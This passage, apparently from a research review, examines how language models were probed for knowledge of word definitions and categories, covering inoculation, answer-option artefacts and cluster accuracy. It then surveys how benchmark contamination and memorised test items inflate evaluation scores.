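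Faulty questions lower cluster accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. If 3% of questions are faulty and the faults are spread at random, ordinary accuracy drops by at most three points. But the chance that a cluster of ten questions contains at least one faulty question is 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%, so a model with perfect knowledge could fail on about a quarter of the concepts. In practice, the faults probably fall in the same clusters, because versions of a question with different distractors share the same answer, and this would make the loss smaller.

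DictionaryQA's dictionary is also based on a 1913 edition, which lacks recent meanings and defines others in dated language, so the questions partly test familiarity with an older style. WordNet's contents appear widely on the web. For example, Vocabulary.com's page on "recite" lists counting, spelling and saying as types of reciting and defines each, which is nearly all the information needed to answer the question about the toddler. That page may be in a language model's training data, and the model could then answer correctly by recalling it, without working out how the concepts are related.

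## What science question-answering models knew when probed

Richardson and Sabharwal trained several models on 34,596 multiple-choice questions from five science collections, one of them based on ARC, and then tested the models on the WordNet and dictionary probes. BERT and RoBERTa read the question with one option at a time, score each pair, and pick the highest-scoring option.

For comparison, the researchers also trained ESIM, an earlier network that starts from ready-made word representations but has no pre-training on whole sentences. RoBERTa had extra training on reading-comprehension questions from exams, so better pre-training may not be the only reason it outperformed BERT.

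### Scores before any training on the probes

The table gives percentage accuracy on the final test questions, where guessing would score about 20%. The "Probe only" column shows the better of the GloVe- and ELMo-based networks, which learned from 3,000 probe questions and no science questions. ESIM here uses GloVe.

| Probe | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | Probe only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
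| Definitions | 28.3 | 55.7 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 91.2 |
| Synonymy | 26.1 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 87.4 |
| Hypernymy | 33.0 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 96 |
| Hyponymy | 24.8 | 27.0 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 95.5 |
| Word sense | 32.5 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 95.6 |

Without training on any probe questions, RoBERTa outscored the networks trained on them on every probe except hyponymy. Because it could not have learned clues peculiar to the probes, its scores are the study's cleanest evidence that a science model had learned definitions and categories. It still scored 14 points below people on definitions and about 40 points below them on word sense.

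RoBERTa may not have got this knowledge from science questions. Richardson and Sabharwal found no substantial difference between concepts that appeared in the science training data and concepts that did not. The knowledge could have come from pre-training, but they suggest that the example sentences in the questions may also have helped. They could not separate what a model learned in pre-training from what it learned later.

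RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88% with random distractors to 64% when the distractors were concepts directly above or below the one in question. On hyponymy questions with sister distractors, accuracy also fell from 47% when the right answer was one link below the concept to 15% when it was four.

That 15% is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that RoBERTa preferred the distractors. Distance in WordNet may explain why. A sister is two links from the concept, one up to the shared parent and one down. A model that picks the most closely related option, without knowing which concept is a kind of which, would tend to be right when the answer is one link away and wrong when it is four links away.

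### Inoculation

A model can also score low on a probe because the wording is unfamiliar. To reduce this problem, Richardson and Sabharwal briefly trained the models further on a few probe questions, a method called inoculation.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced the method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why models fail on tests such as AddSent. They trained a model a little further on examples from the difficult test, then scored it on both that test and the original. If the score on the difficult test rises to near the original score, and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, possibly because one has an artefact that the other lacks.

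One difficult test added the empty phrase "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, and ESIM was less accurate on these than on ordinary items. Further training on 100 of the altered examples closed more than 90% of that gap, and ESIM remained accurate on ordinary items. Training helped little on a test with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that read words letter by letter.

Richardson and Sabharwal used inoculation to bring out what a model already knows. For each probe they continued training the science model on k probe questions, with k no higher than 3,000. They repeated this under J different settings, mainly of the learning rate and the number of training steps, and kept the version with the best average score on the new and original tasks:

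M<sub>*</sub> = arg max over M ∈ {M<sub>1</sub>, …, M<sub>J</sub>} of AVG(S<sub>new</sub>(M), S<sub>orig</sub>(M))

S<sub>new</sub> is accuracy on the probe, and S<sub>orig</sub> is accuracy on about 4,000 science questions. The formula averages the two. Suppose one setting scores 90% on the probe and 60% on the science questions, while another scores 84% and 74%. Their averages are 75% and 79%, so the second setting is chosen despite its lower probe score.

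The inoculation cost is the drop in science accuracy that remains:

cost = S<sub>orig</sub> before inoculation − S<sub>orig</sub> after inoculation

The table shows test accuracy after inoculation with up to 3,000 questions, with the cost in percentage points in brackets.

| Probe | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 42.4 (6.3) | 84.1 (1.2) | 89.3 (1.3) |
| Synonymy | 47.3 (6.8) | 79.7 (0.4) | 81.3 (1.3) |
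| Hypernymy | 52.9 (5.7) | 82.7 (0.5) | 87.7 (0.7) |
| Hyponymy | 61.1 (5.1) | 88.0 (0.9) | 89.4 (1.6) |
| Word sense | 55.3 (7.1) | 79.1 (2.8) | 85.9 (2.2) |

After inoculation, RoBERTa came within 2 to 10 points of the human scores. BERT did almost as well as RoBERTa, even on hyponymy, where BERT had scored only 27.0% before inoculation. Accuracy still fell with more links and closer distractors, so unfamiliar wording had not caused those effects.

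Models often needed only a small number of training examples to improve substantially on the probes. On hyponymy questions with two links and random distractors, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 59% to 77% after 100 examples. Richardson and Sabharwal call this "strong evidence of prior competence". One hundred questions cannot contain the facts needed for thousands of other concepts, and the model lost little accuracy on science questions, which shows that it hadn't sacrificed that ability to specialise in the probe. On this view, the model already had the knowledge, and the examples taught it how to answer in the new format.

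The small loss of accuracy is partly due to the selection formula, which rejects versions that do much worse on the original science questions. But ESIM went through the same selection and lost 5 to 7 points. RoBERTa does not always adapt without loss either. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tested inferences from tables, inoculating RoBERTa with 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on altered items but reduced it on the original tests.

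When the inoculation data included one or two science questions for every probe question, BERT and RoBERTa improved on the probes and lost less accuracy on science questions, while ESIM got worse at both.

### Prior knowledge or clues in the probe

A simple clue in a probe can also explain fast learning. Liu and colleagues found one in a test of numerical reasoning, on which ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples. In one item, the model must decide whether "350 pounds of cement" implies "less than 750 pounds". ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and a program with three simple rules scored over 80%. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these were labelled "neutral".

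In that case, ESIM's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items fell substantially, which was a warning sign. A small drop in accuracy on the original task after inoculation therefore rules out only shortcuts that would lower that accuracy. Models may solve the hypernymy probe by preferring general terms, and that preference might not affect their answers to science questions at all. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the concern that inoculated models overfit to artefacts in the difficult test.

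The hypernymy probe gives the most reason for doubt. Given both the question and the options, the RoBERTa science model scored 53.2% on the development questions before inoculation and 77.7% after. A RoBERTa model trained on the probe without the questions scored 62.3%, so clues in the options could more than account for the science model's gain of 24.5 points.

On the test questions the order is reversed. The science model before inoculation scored 71.0%, and the choices-only model scored 57.3%. Annotators had removed test questions that people answered wrongly, which probably contributed to the reversal because an unclear question can mislead a model that reads it but doesn't affect one that sees only the options.

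A rough calculation, which is not in the study, shows how much a model could gain from the clues alone. Let a be its accuracy before inoculation and c the choices-only accuracy. Assume that knowledge and clues each either settle a question or are no help, that they are independent of each other, and that the model otherwise guesses among five options. If it keeps its old knowledge and learns nothing but the clues, then

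expected accuracy = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c) / 0.8

For the hypernymy development questions, the formula gives 1 − 0.468 × 0.377 / 0.8, or 78%, almost exactly RoBERTa's 77.7%. The table gives the formula's results for the test questions, using the best of the three choices-only scores for each probe. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | RoBERTa before | Choices-only | Expected from learning the clues | RoBERTa after |
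|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 77.1 | 28.6 | 80 | 89.3 |
| Synonymy | 64.2 | 40.1 | 73 | 81.3 |
| Hypernymy | 71.0 | 57.3 | 85 | 87.7 |
| Hyponymy | 58.6 | 37.5 | 68 | 89.4 |
| Word sense | 55.1 | 32.1 | 62 | 85.9 |

On hypernymy, inoculation adds almost no evidence of prior knowledge. RoBERTa's score of 71.0% before it had seen any probe questions is better evidence. On hyponymy and word sense, RoBERTa gained over 20 points more after inoculation than the clues in the answer options would explain.

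Part of that extra gain could come from patterns that link questions to their answers, which a choices-only model cannot detect. The networks trained only on the probes give some idea of how much a model can learn from 3,000 examples. They reached 64.2% on hyponymy and 53.5% on word sense, far below RoBERTa's 89.4% and 85.9%. But the choices-only tests showed that a pre-trained model finds more patterns than a simple network, so the comparison understates what RoBERTa could have learned from the examples.

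A stricter test would train a model on one group of concepts and test it on an unrelated group. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) did something close to this in *The LLM Bottleneck*, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about classifying plants in photographs. They then gave its language component text questions about animals, such as which phylum the anemone fish belongs to. The share of animal species it classified correctly at every level rose from 52.1% to 65.6%.

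Questions about plants supply no facts about fish, so the model must have either become better at using knowledge it already had or learned a general way of handling such questions. It gained more on plants, 20.7 points, and some of that gain could come from new knowledge. The experiment supports the reasoning behind inoculation, but it doesn't show how much of RoBERTa's earlier gain had the same cause.

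### Cluster accuracy

The table compares accuracy per question with cluster accuracy, the share of concepts for which every answer is right. It gives Richardson and Sabharwal's results, in per cent, for RoBERTa after inoculation on the development questions. The last column is for the best choices-only model. The "If independent" column is a rough calculation that is not in the study. It raises accuracy per question to the power of the average cluster size, which is 10 for definitions, 6 for synonymy, 5 for hypernymy and 11 for hyponymy.

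| Probe | Accuracy per question | If independent | Cluster accuracy | Choices-only cluster accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 88.9 | 31 | 75.0 | 14.7 |
| Synonymy | 81.1 | 28 | 61.7 | 18.5 |
| Hypernymy | 77.2 | 27 | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Hyponymy | 81.1 | 10 | 36.7 | 4.1 |

If RoBERTa's errors on definitions were independent, it would answer every question correctly for only about 31% of concepts (0.889<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.31). It did so for 75.0%, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that its knowledge of definitions is fairly robust.

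RoBERTa's cluster accuracy on hyponymy was only 36.7%, but this is also well above the roughly 10% expected if errors were independent. It knew something about most concepts but seldom everything the probe asked, and it made errors on nearly two thirds of them. If all clusters were the same size, it would have missed about 30% of the questions on those concepts, or three in eleven, compared with about 44% on the definitions it had not fully mastered.

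The independent-error figures are too low for a fair comparison. Cluster sizes vary, and small clusters are much easier to get entirely right. If half the definition clusters had one question and the other half had 19, the average would still be ten, but a model with independent errors would get about 50% of clusters fully correct. Questions in a cluster also often share a right answer and differ only in their distractors, so a model that picks the right answer once is likely to pick it again.

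The choices-only model, which sees the answer choices but not the questions, answered 26.7% of definition questions correctly. At that rate it would almost never get ten independent questions right, yet it answered every question correctly for 14.7% of the concepts. RoBERTa did so for 75.0%. The gap was smaller on hypernymy, where the choices-only model got every question right for 34.6% of concepts and RoBERTa for 54.0%. A model can answer consistently by relying on a consistent clue, so high cluster accuracy does not by itself show that it understands a concept.

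### More links and rarer concepts in later models

No published study appears to have run these five probes on current language models, so readers have to use tests with other questions to judge whether the findings still hold. Most of those tests used models from 2024 or early 2025.

Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, tested 18 models on ten classification systems, from eBay's product categories to a database of over two million biological groups. They asked whether one category was a type of another, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In the harder questions, the wrong parent category was a sibling of the correct one. GPT-4 answered 92.1% of these correctly for eBay, 65.3% for biology and 62.6% for Glottolog, a classification of the world's languages.

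Accuracy also tended to fall from the broadest categories to the most specific. Each question covered a single link, so this is a different effect from the one Richardson and Sabharwal found, and chain length cannot explain it. The specific categories are probably just less familiar. GPT-4, for example, correctly identified Sinitic as a type of Sino-Tibetan language but did not identify Hailu as a type of Hakka Chinese.

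Biology was an exception, since most models improved suddenly when the questions reached individual species. This seems to be because the full name of a species begins with the name of its genus, so a model can match *Verbascum chaixii* to the genus *Verbascum* without knowing anything about the plant.

These scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Claude 3 Opus got 24.4% of the harder Glottolog questions right, but it replied "I don't know" to 71.4% of them and was correct on about 85% of the rest. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt made models that often declined, such as Llama 2 7B, answer more often, much as inoculation helps models with an unfamiliar format. The examples made little difference to the best models.

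Tan and colleagues tested longer chains more directly by asking for a species' group at each level of the biological hierarchy. An image-matching program chose three wrong options from the same level as the right answer, based on their similarity to a photograph of the species. In the text-only version, the species' name replaced the photograph. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which a model was right at every level. The last two columns use categories from WordNet.

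| Model | Animals | Plants | Birds | WordNet animals | WordNet made objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion parameters | 11.6 | 28.5 | 33.5 | 56.9 | 29.3 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 54.2 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 69.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 52.1 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 42.3 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, placed about 97% of the animal and plant species correctly at every level, including those several links away, so chain length was no longer much of an obstacle for it in biology. But it may have recalled the answers rather than reasoned through the links, because reference works list a species' genus, family, order and phylum together. WordNet's categories rarely appear in such a list, so success in biology is weak evidence about performance on the hyponymy probe.

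This result seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 65.3% on biology in the study by Sun and colleagues, but the tests differed. Sun and colleagues sampled from a database of over two million groups, many obscure, and GPT-4 said "I don't know" to 13.2% of the questions. Tan and colleagues used species that people had photographed, and their multiple-choice questions had no option to decline. *BioSpark* (2025) also reports high accuracy for GPT-4. When asked to write out organisms' classifications without any options, GPT-4 was correct 94.4% to 100% of the time at each level, and some of its apparent errors reflected recent changes in scientific classification.

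GPT-4o did far worse on WordNet's categories for made objects, such as tools and vehicles. It classified only 42.3% of these objects correctly at every level, and the smaller models scored slightly lower. This may be partly because made objects have no classification as settled as biologists' main groups of animals, so a reasonable answer may differ from WordNet's.

The direction of a link still seems to matter. Before inoculation, BERT scored 51.0% on hypernymy (moving from a specific term to a general category) and 27.0% on hyponymy (the reverse). *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) examined the internal states of more recent models and found that they also represent hypernymy better than hyponymy.

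### Closer distractors and word meanings in 2026

In the most recent test, which resembles the word-sense probe, a model chooses among the WordNet meanings of a word in a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ran 57 language models on it in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. The best reached 95.6%, and models from the leading companies clustered around 95%. These scores are not directly comparable with RoBERTa's 85.9% after inoculation, because the earlier probe used a 1913 dictionary. Even so, distractors that are other meanings of the same word no longer cause many errors.

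Philippov and colleagues had first corrected the answer key. They used a panel of models to flag suspicious items, which three professional lexicographers then reviewed independently. Decisions required agreement from two of the three. The team changed 211 answers and deleted 56 items. The procedure may slightly favour the models, because nobody reviewed the unflagged items, so any errors shared by the panel and the answer key would have remained.

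The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items, with a Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.537. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, both agreement among the experts and model accuracy rose. A top model did about as well as the experts under three of four ways of grouping the meanings, but it was still significantly worse with WordNet's original distinctions.

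Close distractors therefore account for many of the remaining errors, but these errors are harder to interpret than RoBERTa's because, on some items, WordNet separates meanings that trained readers cannot reliably tell apart. Richardson and Sabharwal also found that distractors close to the answer in WordNet lowered accuracy most. Unclear distinctions may explain some of that effect, since a program generated the large development sets and annotators answered only samples of the test questions.

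The new scores still depend on the models having a list of definitions to choose from. Philippov and colleagues describe this accuracy as an upper limit on what the models could achieve without the list.

### Inconsistent knowledge of a single concept

Of the three weaknesses in the science models, inconsistency within a concept has the most support in later work. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses a measure close to cluster accuracy. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers a question about a specific thing and every version of that question that replaces the thing with a more general category. The results of Tan and colleagues show why such a measure is useful. Qwen2.5-VL had only three levels to name for each bird species, yet it missed at least one for about a third of the species.

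Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied inconsistency outside taxonomies. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short exam with well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual mistakes and show that a person understands a concept.

They call such a set of questions a keystone. An interpretation f labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. S is a keystone if it is a smallest set of examples for which

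f ∈ F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two examples reveal it. A language model may misunderstand concepts in different ways from people, so correct answers to the few questions that would expose a person's misunderstanding may not show that the model understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model answers these keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

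Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly classified the word as not rhyming.

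When judging examples, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The published failure rate is 0.55 because guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 mean chance performance. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest failure rate on this task but tied for the highest on editing.

The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also apply it. This is plausible for rhyme but less so for psychological biases, where the examples were posts from an online forum and the researchers needed behavioural scientists to label them. Somebody could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with an expert about a particular post. Writing a poem to a scheme takes skill as well as knowledge of the scheme. Some failures may therefore be ordinary errors of judgement or execution.

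The gap between defining a concept and applying it is important because these models did well on many benchmarks of their time. RoBERTa also did best on definitions, and Richardson and Sabharwal found its weaker grasp of hyponymy only because they asked about the same concepts in other ways. However, the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and neither their results nor those of Tan and colleagues show how often 2026 models contradict themselves about a concept.

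## Test questions and answers already seen in training

A model can also answer a question correctly because it saw the same question during training. The questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions were randomly divided into training and test sets. No question appears verbatim in both sets, but many appear in both with slightly different wording. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) counts these reworded questions and measures how much models gained from them.

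### Repeated questions and repeated answers

A program found repeated answers by checking whether any accepted answer to a test question was also an accepted answer in the training set, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Finding repeated questions required human judgement. For 1,000 random items from each test set, three annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for one that asked the same thing. Two people both checked 100 items and agreed 93% of the time.

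The table shows the percentage of each test set that falls into each of three groups. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction and are approximate, because the number of repeated questions was estimated from a sample.

| Dataset | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 31 | 36 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 38 | 28 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 30 | 42 |

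Most of the repeats were obvious. In a sample of 100, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Recognising another five as repeats took real understanding. In one of these, the test question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, while the training question asks where Aidan founded a monastery and mentions that a 1970s folk-rock band shares the island's name.

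### Three abilities in one score

Lewis and colleagues compared three kinds of system. The closed-book models were the largest T5 and BART, a smaller model of the same type. The retrieval models (FiD, RAG and DPR) search Wikipedia for passages and either extract an answer from them or use them to compose one. The two nearest-neighbour programs find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer. One compares words, and the other numerical representations of whole questions. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in per cent.

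| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (retrieval) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (retrieval) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (retrieval) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5 (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, representations | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
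| Nearest neighbour, words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Each group tests a different ability. A repeated question only requires a model to recognise it and recall the answer. When only the answer is repeated, the model can choose from the answers it saw in training. The last group requires an answer that never occurred in the training set, which a nearest-neighbour program cannot give.

Overall scores do not show these differences. BART scored 26.5%, about the same as a program that only looks up old questions (26.7%), and it almost never produced a new answer. T5 was less than five points behind DPR overall, but it was eight points ahead on repeated questions and only half as accurate as DPR on new ones. Repeated questions accounted for about 70% of T5's correct answers and less than half of FiD's.

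Closed-book models sometimes do about as well as retrieval models on new answers. On the no-overlap part of WebQuestions, T5 scored 22.0%, about the same as RAG and DPR.

Memory does not explain all of the drop across the columns. People ask about well-known facts more often, so repeated questions are probably easier. Lewis and colleagues also point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, seldom appear in the no-overlap group. Comparing systems on the same questions largely avoids this problem. T5's score fell 68 points from the first group to the last, while FiD's fell 37, so T5 depended more on having seen the question. Researchers have since used the same groups to study how models handle passages with a substituted answer.

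### Which kinds of prior exposure count as cheating

Lewis and colleagues could compare the test questions with the training questions because both were public. The companies behind most current language models do not publish their training data, which may include the test items as well as the facts needed to answer them. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap counts as contamination.

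A model that read in an encyclopaedia that Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882 has the knowledge a closed-book test is meant to detect. A model that read a copy of the test gives the same answer, and in a sense it also knows the fact, but its score is a less reliable guide to how it would answer other questions. A test samples a few thousand facts out of millions, and the score is a fair estimate of how many of the rest the model knows only if it learned the sampled facts in the same way as the others. A model that learned them from the test could know almost nothing else.

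*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for cases where a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data. It treats training on similar questions as a separate practice, "benchmaxxing". *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes a much broader view, in which a model has an unfair advantage if its training data included closely related information that points to the answer. Taken literally, that would make the encyclopaedia article on Roosevelt an unfair advantage, and no knowledge test could be free of contamination.

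Experimental evidence supports counting reworded test items as contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. The models improved on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded items could raise these scores about as much as exact copies. Training on merely similar items had no such effect. Reworded items therefore raise a benchmark score without improving the broader ability it is meant to measure, and filters that look for matching text do not catch them.

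### Searching for test items in web text

The simplest check is to search text collections for the test items. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in a collection. The table gives the percentage of dirty items. The Pile and DCLM are collections made for training language models, and the last two columns are raw web crawls from early 2025.

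| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM | First crawl | Second crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For benchmarks with a passage, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage and not the question, so the figure for SQuAD is less alarming than it looks. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on one of those articles has not necessarily been trained on the test questions.

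For the other benchmarks in the table, they searched for the question. A language model sorted all the dirty items, and in DCLM, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9% appeared without an answer, which would help a model much less.

The search requires exact matches, so it misses reworded items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 items that only an inexact search flagged, including an MMLU question about which disease is caused by a repeated triplet in DNA. Finding an item online also does not show that a particular model trained on it, or remembered it if it did. The results depend heavily on which collection is searched, as the two crawls from early 2025 show.

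Test questions that are easy to find online also tend to be easier to answer, even for a model that hasn't seen them. The BenchMarker audit by Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. It also flagged 38% of the ARC items it checked as contaminated, and models answered these more accurately than the rest. Contamination may have raised accuracy, but simple questions about familiar facts are also more likely to be copied. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method. Three older models had memorised 6.5% to 7.0% of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro's creators dropped most of those questions as too simple. Comparing a model's accuracy on seen and unseen items therefore overstates how much it gained from having seen the items.

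### Getting a model to reproduce the test

A model gives more direct evidence that it saw test items in training when it writes out items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four publicly released base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or passage, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitalization and spacing.

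Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 34.6% of GPQA. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced none of either. All four reproduced less than 0.5% of TriviaQA. Xu and colleagues found at most 2% of GPQA in any of these collections, so ERNIE's result on that benchmark also shows how much a web search can miss.

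*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%.

The adjusted score of 14.2% counts the 85.4% of items that leaked as wrong, so the highest possible score is 14.6%. ERNIE therefore answered about 97% of the remaining items correctly (14.2 / 14.6), compared with about 99% of the leaked ones. It may have been able to answer most of OpenBookQA without any leak, or it may have trained on the remaining items too without reproducing them. The adjusted score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It shows only how much of the original score came from leaked items and therefore can't be trusted.

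This method needs a base model that anyone can run, and it can miss items that a model benefits from but cannot recite. For models available only through a company's interface, researchers hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on 513 MMLU questions with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, hiding either a wrong option or a word of the question. They flagged 72.5% of cases as memorised, while a web search for the same questions had flagged 13.8%.

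The 72.5% figure is almost certainly too high. The models supplied the exact missing word 47.4% of the time, but the rest of a sentence often makes a word easy to guess. They reproduced the hidden wrong option exactly in only 14.2% of cases, and some of those must be guessable too. DeepSeek R1 had no exact matches on either task but more partial matches than any other model, which suggests a processing error.

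New questions provide a better baseline because no model can have memorised them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the hidden-option test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using newly generated questions and three existing benchmarks. All three models guessed the hidden options correctly much less often on the new questions. This is consistent with the models having memorised existing questions, although the existing benchmarks may also have more predictable options.

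Another approach is to look for statistical traces of training. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) had models predict individual words of a document with and without other documents from the same dataset in the prompt. The extra documents usually help with unfamiliar text, but they can disrupt a model's recall of text it has memorised. On 11 base models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences in content may have contributed to this result. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

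It is doubtful that such methods work on actual benchmarks. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several on models that had undergone further training after pre-training. An auditor needs to know which part of a benchmark, such as its training or test questions, a model has trained on, but none of the methods could reliably identify this.

### Rewriting the questions

If a model has memorised the wording of a question, it should do worse when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded items from ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). To find out what the comparison could detect, they also tested 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. Most of these versions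 had been fine-tuned on test items.

Rewording can make a question harder even for clean models, which have not been trained on the test items. On HellaSwag, clean models lost about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the loss of a clean Llama 2 model from each measured loss. After this correction, models trained on the original test items lost an average of 18.7 points, and the method flagged 75% of them. The two models trained only on legitimate training questions showed no loss.

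Among the public models, contamination rarely gave one model much of an advantage over another. The advantage was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases, and the largest was 16.4 points, for a Qwen model on GSM8K. Ranking the models by their scores on reworded questions moved none of them by more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores without changing the order much. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. ERNIE's drop from first to last suggests that their conclusion may not hold for newer models, although counting leaked items as wrong exaggerates the drop.

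The method missed models that had trained on the reworded items, because they did worse on the originals and so appeared uncontaminated. Xiao and Cheng detected them only by adding newly written questions, on which these models scored 33 points lower than on the reworded ones.

A more general problem is that a model may still recognise a reworded question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of changing questions on ten models and five benchmarks. They selected models that showed no sign of contamination, and then trained them on the test items. Two measures describe each change:

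- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change.
- **Resistance** is the share of changed questions on which a model gets the same result whether or not it has trained on the originals.

A good change would score close to 1 on both. The table shows MMLU results after three rounds of training on the test items.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
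|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Six changes combined | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| New question testing recall of related facts | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Replacing some words with synonyms removed very little of the advantage gained by training on the test questions. That training changed 15% of the results on the original wording and 14% on the reworded questions. Larger changes removed more of the advantage but altered what the question tested. One elaborate rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added a reference to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. None of the 20 changes did well at both removing the advantage and preserving what the question tested. A large drop in score after rewording is good evidence of memorisation if models that never saw the questions do not drop too, but a small drop does not rule memorisation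 out.

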